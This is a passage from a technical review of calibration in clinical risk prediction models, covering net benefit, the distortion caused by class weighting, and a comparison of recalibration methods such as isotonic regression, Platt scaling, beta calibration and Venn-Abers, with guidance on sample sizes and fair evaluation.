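Net benefit counts the patients a model correctly selects for treatment and subtracts a penalty for those it selects unnecessarily. The penalty comes from the treatment threshold t, the lowest risk at which treatment is worthwhile. At a 10% threshold, each unnecessary treatment counts as 1/9 of a necessary one. In general the weight is the odds at the threshold, t/(1 − t). If TP is the number of treated patients who have the event, FP the number of treated patients who do not, and n the number of all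 patients, then

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare net benefit to a wine importer's profit, with the threshold as the exchange rate between income and costs. Net benefit is measured in true positives, so a value of 0.07 is equivalent to treating 7 patients in every 100, all with the disease, and nobody else.

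A decision curve plots a model's net benefit against the treatment threshold t, over the range of thresholds that doctors might reasonably use. It also plots the net benefit of treating nobody, which is 0, and of treating everybody, which is π − (1 − π) × t/(1 − t) if a share π of patients have the event. Treating everybody has a positive net benefit when t is below π and a negative one when t is above π. A model is worth using at a threshold only if its net benefit there exceeds that of both strategies.

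At a threshold of 50%, the original risks select patients 6 to 10, of whom four had the event and one did not. False positives have a weight of 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the net benefit is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Halving the risks lowers the highest to 0.475, so no patient reaches the threshold and the net benefit is 0. The table gives several points on the decision curves.

| Threshold | Original risks | Halved risks | Treat everybody |
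|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0 | −0.67 |

The halved risks do better at 25% by chance, because the sample is small. A 25% cut-off on the halved risks selects the same patients as a 50% cut-off on the original risks, so it leaves out patients 4 and 5, whose original risks were 30% and 40% and who happened not to have the event. In a large group of patients whose true risks were 30% and 40%, leaving them untreated would reduce the net benefit.

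Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, rewrites the formula in a way that ties it to calibration. If the model selects a share s of the patients, and r is the event rate among them, then TP/n = s × r and FP/n = s × (1 − r), which gives

net benefit = s × (r − t)/(1 − t).

At a threshold of 50%, the original risks select half the patients, whose event rate is 0.8, so the formula again gives 0.5 × 0.3/0.5 = 0.3. A model therefore beats treating nobody exactly when the event rate among the patients it selects is above the threshold, and it beats treating everybody exactly when the event rate among the patients it leaves out is below the threshold. The halved risks fail the second condition at a threshold of 20%, because they leave out patients 1 to 4, one of whom had the event, a rate of 25%.

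When a model overestimates risk, low-risk patients tend to be treated, and using the model can be worse than treating nobody, especially at treatment thresholds above the overall event rate. Underestimation tends to leave high-risk patients untreated, which can make using the model worse than treating everybody, especially at thresholds below that rate.

A miscalibrated model can still be useful. ADNEX predicted too few malignant tumours, but at a 10% threshold it selected 414 women with a malignant tumour and only 164 without one, from a total of 894 women. Its net benefit was 0.44, against 0.43 for operating extensively on everybody. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, note that some researchers call miscalibration harmful only when it makes a model's net benefit lower than that of treating everybody and that of treating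 nobody. They consider this too lenient, because a model that does better than both strategies may still miss much of the benefit that recalibration would bring.

### How class weighting shifts every risk

Class weighting multiplies the odds of the event by the weight, and the loss function shows why. Take a group of patients with true risk p, and suppose that each patient with the event counts w times in training. If the model gives the group a risk of q, its average log loss is

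−w × p × ln(q) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q).

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = w × p/(1 − p).

The best risk under the weighted loss has w times the true odds, so weighting adds ln(w) to every patient's log-odds.

This shift changes the calibration intercept to −ln(w) but leaves the AUC and the calibration slope unchanged. The true log-odds equal the predicted log-odds minus ln(w), so the regression that estimates the slope gives a coefficient of exactly 1 and a constant of −ln(w).

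Balancing the groups by resampling has the same effect, as the table shows for three of the clinical datasets Andersen and colleagues studied. After balancing, the expected intercept is minus the logarithm of the ratio of patients without the event to patients with it.

| Condition and model | Training data | AUC | Slope | Intercept | Expected intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | Original | 0.76 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0 |
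| | Balanced by duplicating patients | 0.76 | 0.98 | −2.08 | −2.08 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | Original | 0.83 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0 |
| | Balanced by discarding patients | 0.82 | 0.98 | −1.83 | −1.82 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, AutoGluon (an automated mix of models) | Original | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0 |
| | Balanced by discarding patients | 0.84 | 1.01 | −3.51 | −3.18 |

In the two diabetes datasets, balancing moved the slope closer to 1. A researcher who checked only the AUC and the slope would have concluded that balancing did no harm, or even helped. In other cases, resampling worsened the slope, most severely when it used synthetic patients. Across all ten datasets, the AUC typically fell by 0.002 to 0.01, while the Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080.

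Miscalibration can have a large effect on decisions. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues fitted models of ovarian cancer risk to data from 2,695 premenopausal women, 19% of whom had a malignant tumour, and tested them on another 674. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing the classes, but the calibration intercept was about 0.05 without balancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. Balancing multiplies the predicted odds by about 4.2 here, so a predicted risk of 30% corresponds to a true risk of about 9%. At thresholds of 30% and above, the balanced models had negative net benefit, so doctors would have done better to treat nobody than to use them.

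Modellers often balance their data because an ordinary model with a 50% cut-off misses most patients with a rare event. At that cut-off, Van den Goorbergh and colleagues' models trained on unbalanced data detected only about 30% of the malignant tumours. Lowering the cut-off to 19% gave about the same sensitivity and specificity as balancing, without distorting the predicted risks.

When the weight is known, an analyst can reverse the shift by dividing the predicted odds by w. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, tested this on 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of which showed pneumonia. They trained neural networks with several weights, the largest of which counted each X-ray with pneumonia about 99 times as heavily as each one without. As the weight grew, the predicted risks became less calibrated, almost exactly as the formula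 predicts, and the correction restored their calibration. Unlike isotonic regression, the correction needs no calibration patients.

The correction fails if training does not produce the full shift. Goto (2026), in *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers*, found this in boosted trees that recommended bank products, with weights from 78 to several million. About 17% of the predictions were stored as exactly 1.0, and no function of the stored risks can separate tied predictions. Some boosting software also limits how far each tree can move a prediction, so the total shift may fall short of ln(w). Isotonic regression recovered most of the lost performance, while dividing by the weight did not. Clinical weights are usually far smaller, but checking the corrected risks on separate patients is still safer than relying on the formula.

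### A screening audit of 442,067 people

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on a US telephone survey from 2022. The models estimated whether a person had ever had a diagnosed heart attack, which 5.68% of the 442,067 respondents reported. Eight were conventional models trained with class weights: two versions of logistic regression, a random forest, three kinds of boosted trees, a neural network and an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a readable curve for each input. The other two, TabPFN and TabICL, are pretrained on many tables of data, need no further training and were used without class weights.

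They repeated the analysis with five random splits, each with 60% of respondents for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They fitted isotonic regression on the validation set and evaluated it on the test set. Their main analysis left out two inputs that usually follow a heart diagnosis: a previous diagnosis of angina or coronary disease, and a chest CT scan.

The AUCs of the ten models ranged only from 0.8395 to 0.8440, so there was almost no reason to prefer one to another on discrimination, but their calibration was very different.

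| Models | ECE |
|---|---|
| Eight conventional models, with class weights | 0.234 to 0.291 |
| TabPFN and TabICL, without weights | 0.010 |
| Explainable boosting machine, refitted without weights | 0.0031 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees), refitted without weights | 0.0019 |
| All ten models after isotonic regression | 0.005 or less |

The weighted models' ECEs were about four to five times the event rate. If these models overestimated risk in every bin, the ECE equals the gap between the mean predicted risk and the event rate, so they predicted an average risk of 29% to 35% for a condition that fewer than 6% of people reported. Balanced weights multiply the odds by 94.32/5.68, or 16.6, which turns a true risk of 1% into 14%, 5.68% into 50% and 20% into 81%.

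The calibration slopes of the weighted models were between 0.91 and 1.20, close to ideal, but the average prediction was wrong by a factor of five or more. Refitting two of the models without weights removed the error with no other changes needed, which is good evidence that the weights caused it. The result is also a counterexample to the advice from Van Calster and colleagues that the calibration slope is enough when researchers test a model on the population it came from, because the test and training respondents came from the same survey. That advice holds only for models trained without weights or resampling.

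A doctor who used the weighted risks with a 10% threshold would treat everyone with a true risk above about 0.7%. That is close to treating everybody, which has a net benefit of −0.048 at this threshold. After isotonic regression, all the competitive models had positive net benefit at thresholds from 1% to 30%. Positive net benefit shows only that a model is better than treating nobody. At thresholds below 5.68%, treating everybody also has positive net benefit, so a useful model must have a higher net benefit than that.

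Isotonic regression did not change the models' discrimination. It left them with an ECE of 0.005 or less, which is small in absolute terms but can be up to a tenth of the event rate. Without weights, CatBoost had an ECE of 0.0019, which is about as low as this measure can go. With 88,413 people in a test set and ten equal-count bins, chance alone could give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of nearly 0.002. For these data, leaving out the weights worked as well as recalibrating the risks afterwards.

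The audit is limited as evidence about clinical prediction, although its limits do not affect the arithmetic of weighting. People reported their own diagnoses, so the survey missed fatal and undiagnosed heart attacks, and the models identified past heart attacks instead of predicting future ones.

### Calibration and ranking in medical image models

*CRS-Bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. A simple classifier was trained on each encoder's output for three tasks: 8 kinds of skin lesion in 25,331 photographs, 5 grades of diabetic eye disease in 3,662 retinal photographs, and 14 findings in 191,229 chest X-rays. The study measured expected calibration error (ECE) with 15 equal-width bins. For the skin and eye tasks, it compares the probability of the model's top choice with how often that choice was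 right, so it does not measure whether a patient's predicted risk of a particular disease is correct.

Encoders that ranked patients well were not reliably well calibrated. Across encoders, the correlation between good discrimination and good calibration was 0.76 on the retinal photographs, −0.03 on the skin photographs and −0.28 on the chest X-rays. Choosing an encoder by its AUC would therefore have helped with calibration only on the retinal photographs.

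In six tests, the researchers recalibrated the classifiers on separate images using isotonic regression or one of three other methods. The ECE fell by 54% to 77%, while the AUC changed by about 0.001. For DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder, the ECE on retinal photographs fell from 0.150 to 0.034. The average reduction in ECE across the six tests was 0.067 (95% interval 0.024 to 0.110). The interval is wide because there were so few tests. The combined result doesn't show how much isotonic regression contributed compared with the other methods.

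Lin and colleagues also degraded the images with blur, compression, lower contrast, noise and cropping, to imitate poor equipment or technique. On the skin photographs, two medical encoders, MedGemma and MedSigLIP, still discriminated well, but their ECE rose by 0.113 and 0.094. On the retinal photographs, LLaVA-Med's ECE rose by 0.128 on average and by 0.418 in the worst case. The ECE of the chest X-ray models rose by no more than 0.038.

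Across 43 combinations of encoder and dataset, the loss of discrimination and the loss of calibration had a correlation of 0.63, so one accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the other. A hospital that monitored only the AUC after changing its cameras could miss a serious loss of calibration. Recalibration could correct the probabilities but could not restore ranking ability lost to poorer images.

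### Calibrated but useless

A model that gives every patient the overall event rate π is calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5. In the heart attack survey, such a model would give everyone a risk of 5.68%. Because the training and test sets have the same share of heart attacks, its ECE on the test set would be almost zero, lower than that of any of the ten real models.

Net benefit shows why the model is useless. At any threshold up to π, it selects everybody, and at any higher threshold it selects nobody. Its decision curve therefore always matches the better of two simple strategies, treating everybody or treating nobody, so a doctor gains nothing by using it.

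Real models with weak predictors come close to this. Hoessly fitted a logistic regression to data from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments, using only the patient's sex and one measure from the electrocardiogram. The model gave nobody a risk above about 23%, so its net benefit was zero at every higher threshold. A model with more predictors, including age and blood pressure, still gave some patients risks above those thresholds, and the event rate among them rose with the threshold.

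A calibrated model, unlike one that only ranks patients well, is guaranteed to do no worse on average than treating everybody or treating nobody. If its risks are right, every group of patients at or above the threshold has an event rate at least as high as the threshold, and every group below it has a lower one, which satisfies Hoessly's two conditions. The ten patients' halved risks had an AUC of 0.84 but did worse than treating everybody at a 20% threshold.

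Discrimination limits how much a model can improve on the simple strategies. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) proves a limit of this kind for versions of the AUC and the area under the decision curve that consider only a fixed set of thresholds. A model with high net benefit across those thresholds must also have a high AUC, but a model with a high AUC can have low net benefit.

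Recalibration can often correct wrong risk estimates without changing the model, but ranking patients better usually requires new predictors or a new model, which is much harder.

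## Isotonic regression compared with other recalibration methods

Isotonic regression can fit almost any rising curve, so it can also fit chance patterns in the data. Other recalibration methods estimate fewer parameters or limit the noise in some other way. The best choice depends on how the model's predicted risks are wrong and how many patients with known outcomes are available.

### Adjusting the intercept

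The simplest method adds one constant to every patient's log-odds. If logit(p) stands for ln(p/(1 − p)), then

logit(new risk) = α + logit(old risk).

The analyst chooses α so that the new risks add up to the number of events. The method multiplies every patient's odds by e^α, so it assumes that all the odds are wrong by the same factor. Class weighting produces this kind of error.

Recalibrating only the intercept, α, does not correct predicted risks that are too spread out or too close together. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 10% for half the patients and 90% for the other half, but the event rates in these groups are 25% and 75%. The predicted and observed totals already match, so α is 0 and the predictions stay at 10% and 90%.

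An analyst who knows how common the disease is may not need any new outcomes. Chen, Sahiner and colleagues (2016), in *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease*, give a formula for a model calibrated on a sample in which the disease is more or less common than in the clinic. If κ is the odds of disease in the clinic divided by the odds in the sample, then

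new risk = κ × old risk / ((κ − 1) × old risk + 1),

which is the same as adding ln(κ) to the log-odds. If half the sample had the disease but only 5% of the clinic's patients do, κ is 1/19. A risk of 50% becomes 5%, and one of 30% becomes 2.2%. The formula assumes that patients with the disease have similar scores in both places, and so do patients without it. It would mislead a family doctor if the sample came from a specialist hospital that sees only advanced cases.

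### Platt scaling

John Platt proposed a two-parameter method in 1999 for support vector machines. Platt scaling fits the curve

new risk = 1/(1 + exp(A × score + B)),

with A and B chosen to minimise log loss. It is a logistic regression with the score as the only predictor. Chen and colleagues point out that this curve is exactly right if the scores of patients with and without the disease follow two normal distributions with the same spread, because the logarithm of the ratio between two such distributions is a straight line. For example, if the scores average 1.2 with the disease and 0 without it, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two groups are equally large, the log-odds of disease are 1.2 × score − 0.72.

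Platt also replaced the outcomes 1 and 0 with the targets (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and 1/(N₋ + 2) to reduce overfitting, where N₊ is the number of events and N₋ the number of non-events. For the ten patients, the targets are 0.86 and 0.14. The fitted risks therefore stay away from 0 and 1 even if the score separates events from non-events perfectly.

Platt scaling can go wrong when the score is already a probability. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) proves that it cannot leave a perfect model unchanged, because no logistic curve in p is a straight line. For example, the curve that passes through 50% with a slope of 1 gives a patient with a risk of 0 a new risk of 12%. Using the log-odds of the old risk as the score solves the problem:

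logit(new risk) = α + β × logit(old risk).

This version is usually called logistic recalibration. It leaves the predicted risks unchanged when α = 0 and β = 1. In the example with risks of 10% and 90%, a slope of 0.5 changes them to exactly 25% and 75%. Among the ten patients, logistic recalibration raises patient 3's risk only from 0.20 to 0.21, whereas isotonic regression raises it to 0.33.

In *The crucial role of machine learning models in predicting current childhood asthma*, Platt scaling raised the ECE of an XGBoost model from 0.0145 to 0.0238. The model's intercept of −0.028 and slope of 0.973 were already close to ideal, so logistic recalibration would hardly have changed it. The researchers probably fitted the Platt curve to the raw probabilities by mistake, which may explain the increase. Isotonic regression lowered the ECE to 0.0123, but a change that small could be due to chance.

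Logistic recalibration uses the log-odds of each prediction, which are infinite for predictions of 0 and 1, so analysts have to clip those predictions first. *From No-Show Prediction to Operational Action*, a study of missed dental appointments, used limits of 0.000001 and 0.999999. A risk of 0.000001 has log-odds of −13.8, so a few wrong predictions at that limit can strongly affect the fitted slope. The curve also has only one slope, so it can't correct high risks without changing low ones.

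### Beta calibration

Beta calibration adds a third parameter, so that the curve can bend differently at each end. For an old risk s,

ln(new odds) = c + a × ln(s) − b × ln(1 − s),

where a and b can't be negative. When a = b, this is logistic recalibration. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, a risk of 5% hardly changes, but a risk of 80% falls to 64%. The formula is exactly right if the scores of patients with and without the event each follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Kull, Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, report that it is as easy to fit as a logistic curve and gives better results for naive Bayes models and AdaBoost.

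Beta calibration's three parameters are still too few for some patterns. The earlier example had four equal groups with predicted risks of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% and event rates of 14%, 20%, 80% and 86%. This pattern is symmetric around 50%, so the best beta curve has a = b and c = 0, which makes it the same as the logistic curve. That curve has a slope of 0.99 and corrects almost none of the error. Isotonic regression would return the four event rates exactly.

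### Histogram binning

Histogram binning divides the old risks into bins, usually with equal counts, and gives every patient the event rate in their bin:

new risk = events in the bin / patients in the bin.

Histogram binning assumes that the true risk is about the same throughout each bin, and the analyst has to choose the number of bins. Van der Laan and Alaa (2025), in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, note that a single bin gives everyone the overall event rate, which is well calibrated but useless for telling patients apart, while one patient per bin only reproduces the outcomes. They show that the squared calibration error on new patients is roughly proportional to the number of bins divided by the number of patients, up to a logarithmic factor. If the number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of patients, this error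 therefore shrinks at about the same rate as with isotonic regression.

Binning gives every patient in a bin the same risk, which discards useful differences between their scores, and it can also reverse patients' order. With five equal-width bins, the ten patients get risks of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, with two patients in each bin, and the AUC falls from 0.84 to 0.82. If risks on a bin edge go in the lower bin instead, patient 2 (old risk 0.10) gets 0.33, while patient 4 (old risk 0.30) gets 0.

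Equal-count bins are a particularly poor choice for rare events. If 1% of patients have the event and there are ten bins, the top bin holds 10% of patients. Even if it contains every event, its event rate is only 10%, so no patient can get a recalibrated risk above that.

Near-isotonic regression is a compromise between binning and isotonic regression. With patients ordered by predicted risk, it allows the fitted risk to fall from one patient to the next, but adds a penalty proportional to the size of each fall. With no penalty, the fitted risks equal the observed outcomes, and with a very large penalty, the method is the same as isotonic regression. *Binary classifier calibration using an ensemble of piecewise linear regression models* averages the fits for many penalties, giving more weight to those that fit the data well relative to their complexity. In the paper's experiments on real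 data, this usually performed significantly better than the other methods and never worse.

### Smoothed isotonic regression

Jiang and colleagues published smoothed isotonic regression at a medical informatics conference in 2011. The analyst fits isotonic regression, takes a representative point from each block, and joins the points with a smooth curve that never falls. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors*, a study that estimates whether genetic variants cause disease, is one current use in biomedical research. The curve consists of cubic pieces, but straight lines work too. If the block points are (m₁, r₁), (m₂, r₂) and so on, where m is the block's median score and r its event rate, a score s between the first two gets

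r₁ + (r₂ − r₁) × (s − m₁)/(m₂ − m₁).

For the ten patients, the points are (0.075, 0), (0.30, 0.33), (0.60, 0.50) and (0.85, 1). Patients 3, 4 and 5, who all had a risk of 0.33 after isotonic regression, now get 0.19, 0.33 and 0.39.

Smoothed isotonic regression assumes that the true risk rises smoothly with the score. It removes most ties, so it loses less discrimination than isotonic regression, but the new risks no longer match the event rates exactly on the fitting data. It also keeps any error in the blocks it starts from, so patient 1 still has a risk of 0, and patients 9 and 10 still have a risk of 1. Wu, Jiang and colleagues, in *I-spline Smoothing for Calibrating Predictive Models*, call the method a heuristic that is not guaranteed to find the best smooth curve. They fit a smooth rising curve directly instead. On three datasets, their method's calibration was 1.4 to 1.6 times as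 good as the average of five competitors, including smoothed isotonic regression.

### Venn-Abers predictors

A Venn-Abers predictor gives each new patient two probabilities. It adds the patient to the calibration set with an outcome of 0, fits isotonic regression, and reads off the patient's risk, p₀. It then repeats the fit with an outcome of 1 to get p₁.

Take a new patient with a score of 0.50, between patients 5 and 6. With an outcome of 0, the patient joins patients 3 to 5 in a block with one event among four, so p₀ is 0.25. With an outcome of 1, the patient joins patients 6 and 7 in a block with two events among three, so p₁ is 0.67. Doctors usually need a single number, and Shaker and Hüllermeier, in *Random forest calibration*, give a formula for merging the pair. If m is the average of p₀ and p₁, then

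merged risk = m + (p₁ − p₀) × (½ − m).

This moves the average towards 50%, and moves it further when the two probabilities are far apart.

| Score of new patient | Isotonic regression (step function, clipped) | Venn-Abers pair | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 and 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 and 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 0.97 | 1 | 0.75 and 1 | 0.78 |

Venn–Abers calibration fits isotonic regression twice, once with the new patient labelled event-free and once with the patient labelled as having the event, then merges the two resulting risks. The merged risk is never exactly 0 or 1. If the 300 patients with the lowest scores were all event-free and a new patient scored below them, the two risks would be 0 and 1/301, and the merged risk would be 0.3%.

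The probability fitted with the patient's actual outcome is perfectly calibrated, whatever the size of the calibration set. This requires only that the new patient and the calibration patients come from the same population. But nobody knows beforehand which of the two probabilities that is, and the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the hospital might have collected. The merged risk has no such guarantee. Van der Laan and Alaa explain that the gap between the two probabilities is wide in small samples and closes as the calibration set grows, so a doctor can also read a wide gap as a sign that there is little evidence.

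### A comparison on tabular data

In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) compared five recalibration methods on 21 kinds of model, using two-outcome prediction tasks from TabArena, a general rather than medical collection of tabular datasets. They divided each dataset into five parts, tested on one part at a time, and set aside some of the remaining cases to fit the recalibration. One of the five methods, Pearsonify, made both log loss and the Brier score worse on average.

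| Method | Mean change in log loss | Share of cases where log loss improved | Mean change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venn-Abers | −14.17% | 63.2% | −4.14% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% | −3.91% |
| Platt scaling | −9.75% | 49.8% | improved |
| Isotonic regression | slightly worse | not stated | −3.74% |

Isotonic regression improved the Brier score almost as much as the two best methods but slightly worsened log loss, probably because it produced risks of exactly 0 and 1. Venn-Abers, which starts from the same isotonic fit but avoids these extremes, improved log loss the most.

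The averages include some very poor models. Naive Bayes, nearest neighbours and a basic neural network tended to have a worse log loss than a constant prediction of the overall event rate, so almost any recalibration would help them. The strongest models, TabICL, CatBoost and the explainable boosting machine, ranked ahead of their own recalibrated versions on log loss. The constant prediction had the best average rank of all 21 models on a calibration measure related to ECE.

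Recalibration accounts for only part of the strong models' losses. The recalibrated models also trained on fewer cases, because some had to go into the calibration set, and Manokhin and Grønhaug note that they can't separate the two effects. The combined effect is still what matters for a hospital with a fixed number of patients. Cross-validation would reduce the loss of training data.

Recalibration may also be unnecessary if the analyst tunes the model well. Shaker and Hüllermeier found that a carefully tuned random forest was at least as well calibrated as recalibrated forests, and that tree depth mattered most.

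### A comparison on image classifiers

*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a claim, based on calibration error alone, that histogram binning was the best recalibration method for image classifiers. Resin split the Brier score into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty, using seven neural networks and two standard sets of everyday photographs, one with 10 categories and one with 100. Each network gives a probability for every category, and the methods recalibrate each category separately. The table gives averages over the seven networks, multiplied by 100.

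| Method | Brier score, 10 categories | Miscalibration | Brier score, 100 categories | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.781 | 0.063 | 0.327 | 0.039 |
| Histogram binning | 1.832 | 0.009 | 0.865 | 0.003 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.779 | 0.027 | 0.333 | 0.021 |
| Smoothed isotonic regression | 0.769 | 0.051 | 0.323 | 0.035 |
| The same, rescaled so that probabilities sum to 1 | 0.764 | 0.047 | 0.320 | 0.033 |

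Histogram binning had by far the lowest miscalibration, but it more than doubled the Brier score. Giving every picture a 1% chance of belonging to each of the 100 categories would produce a Brier score of 0.99, and binning did only slightly better. The share of pictures classified correctly fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. Each category contains only 1% of the pictures, so wide bins may have grouped the few that belonged to a category with many that didn't.

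Isotonic regression reduced miscalibration but lost some discrimination, and its Brier score stayed close to the original. Smoothing recovered the lost discrimination, and the rescaled version had the best Brier score on both sets. The gains were only about 2% because these networks already predicted well. A model for a single disease has no other categories to rescale against, so the fourth row is the closest guide for most clinical models.

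### How many patients isotonic regression needs

The common rule that isotonic regression needs about 1,000 calibration cases comes from Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (2005). They trained models on 4,000 cases from each of eight datasets, two of them medical, and recalibrated them with between 32 and 8,192 further cases. Platt scaling had lower squared error than isotonic regression when the calibration set was smaller than about 200 to 1,000 cases, depending on the model. With 1,000 or more cases, isotonic regression was always at least as good. In their paper on boosting, they put the boundary for boosted trees at about 2,000 cases.

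The rule is based on the number of cases, but for a rare disease the number of events matters more. The event rate averaged 27% across the eight datasets (range 3% to 53%), so a calibration set of 1,000 had about 270 events on average. If 2% of patients have the disease, 13,500 patients are needed to get that many. The rule also relies on squared error, which penalizes mistaken predictions of 0 or 1 less than log loss does. For logistic regression, neural networks and averaged decision trees, which were already well calibrated, recalibration made little difference with large calibration sets and did harm with small ones.

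A rough calculation shows why no single sample size marks the point where isotonic regression starts to do better than logistic recalibration. Each fitted parameter adds about p(1 − p)/n to the average squared error of the new risks, where p is the risk and n is the number of calibration patients. Logistic recalibration fits two parameters. Isotonic regression fits one per block, and the number of blocks grows roughly with the cube root of n, so the table assumes it equals the cube root. The table gives the typical chance error for risks around 10%, in percentage points. The last column shows how large the error from the logistic curve's shape must be before isotonic regression does better.

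| Calibration patients | Isotonic regression | Logistic recalibration | Break-even shape error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

With 1,000 patients, isotonic regression is better only if the best logistic curve is typically wrong by about 2.7 percentage points or more. The real threshold is probably higher, because the calculation leaves out the error from assigning the same risk to every patient in a block.

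Medical evidence also suggests that 1,000 cases is often too few. Chen and colleagues simulated scores for 30 to 300 patients with a disease and as many without it. Isotonic regression had a clearly larger error than Platt scaling at every size, even when the true curve was not logistic. They also calibrated a program that finds lung nodules on CT scans, using 360 nodules and 2,314 false alarms. The average 95% confidence interval for a recalibrated risk was 5.5 percentage points wide with isotonic regression and 2.6 with Platt scaling.

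In small clinical studies, isotonic regression has been especially unreliable for high risks. *Probability calibration-based prediction of recurrence rate*, a lymphoma study, found that it lowered the expected calibration error of three models but raised their maximum calibration error. The large errors were among patients with high predicted risks, probably because there were too few recurrences to fit that part of the curve.

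Christodoulou, Vamvouras and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated and explainable multiparametric MRI radiomics for differentiating tumor positive disease*, fitted isotonic regression and Platt scaling to 179 brain scans from patients treated for glioblastoma and tested them on 45 others. Isotonic regression had a slightly better Brier score (0.127 against 0.132) but a much worse log loss (0.611 against 0.407). Over 45 scans, the difference in log loss adds up to 9.2, so one or two confident but wrong predictions could account for all of it.

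*Calibrating machine learning approaches for probability estimation*, by Ojeda, Jansen and colleagues, used simulations to compare many methods for adapting a medical model to a new population. Logistic recalibration and beta calibration consistently did best, and methods that used the log-odds generally did better than those that used the raw probabilities.

### Choosing a method for the data available

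No study has established exact cut-offs by number of events, so those in the following table are a judgement based on this evidence. They refer to the number of patients with the rarer outcome, usually the event, and apply only if the model needs recalibrating.

| Calibration patients with the rarer outcome | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| None, but the disease frequency is known | Chen and colleagues' formula |
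| Fewer than 100 | Intercept alone |
| 100 to 300 | Logistic recalibration on the log-odds |
| 300 to 1,000 | Logistic or beta calibration, compared with Venn-Abers or smoothed isotonic regression |
| More than 1,000 | Isotonic regression, preferably smoothed if ranking matters |

Even the intercept is uncertain with few events. For a rare disease, the intercept's standard error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of events, so with 50 events the 95% interval for the odds runs from about a quarter below the estimate to about a third above it.

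An analyst can compare plausible methods by cross-validation within the calibration set. Comparing them on the patients used for fitting would favour isotonic regression. When the Brier scores are within 0.002 of each other, *Predicting 5-Year Mortality After Prosthetic Joint Infection* sensibly ranks beta calibration above Platt scaling, and Platt scaling above isotonic regression.

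## Comparing a model before and after recalibration

A fair comparison tests the original and recalibrated risks on the same patients, using none of the patients whose data were used to fit the model or the recalibration. Many published comparisons meet only some of these conditions, and some would have shown an improvement regardless of the data.

### Separate patients for fitting and judging

Isotonic regression passes every common calibration check on the patients used to fit it. Each block's recalibrated risk equals its observed event rate, so the ECE is zero for any number of bins, provided patients with the same recalibrated risk stay in the same bin. The O:E ratio is 1.

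The calibration slope is 1 for a similar reason. Logistic regression chooses the intercept and slope so that the errors (outcome minus predicted risk) add up to zero, and so that they still do when each is multiplied by the patient's log-odds. Within a block, the errors already add up to zero and everyone has the same log-odds, so an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 meet both conditions. Patients with risks of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so the analyst has to leave them out. All of this would also be true if the scores were random numbers, so perfect calibration on the patients used for fitting is no evidence that the recalibration works.

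The ten invented patients show how large the difference can be. Isotonic regression fitted to the five odd-numbered patients gives a risk of 0 at a score of 0.05, 1/3 from 0.20 to 0.65 and 1 at 0.85. Fitted to the five even-numbered patients, it gives 0 up to a score of 0.30 and 1 from 0.55. Suppose each patient is given the risk from the fit that left them out, using the step function for scores between those in the fit. Patient 3, who had the event, then gets a risk of 0, and patient 7, who did not, gets 1.

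| Measure | Original risks | Isotonic, tested on the fitting patients | Isotonic, tested on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Log loss | 0.48 | 0.33 | infinite |
| AUC | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| ECE, five equal-width bins | 0.13 | 0 | 0.30 |

On the patients used to fit it, isotonic regression improves all four measures. On the other half, it worsens all four, and the recalibrated model's Brier score is higher than the 0.25 from giving everyone a risk of 50%. Five patients are far too few for isotonic regression, so real studies will rarely give results this bad, but testing on the fitting patients always makes the method look better than it is.

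Swapping halves like this is called cross-fitting, and it suits studies that can't spare a separate test set. Analysts usually make five or ten parts instead of two and rotate them as in cross-validation. Every patient then has a recalibrated risk that does not depend on their own outcome. The combined result measures how well the method works, not one particular curve, because each part gets a slightly different curve and the hospital would normally refit on everyone before using the model. The different curves can also reorder patients from different parts, so calculating the AUC within each part and averaging the results is safer.

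An analyst who tries both isotonic regression and Platt scaling has to choose between them without using the test patients' data. The same applies to any other choice that uses outcomes.

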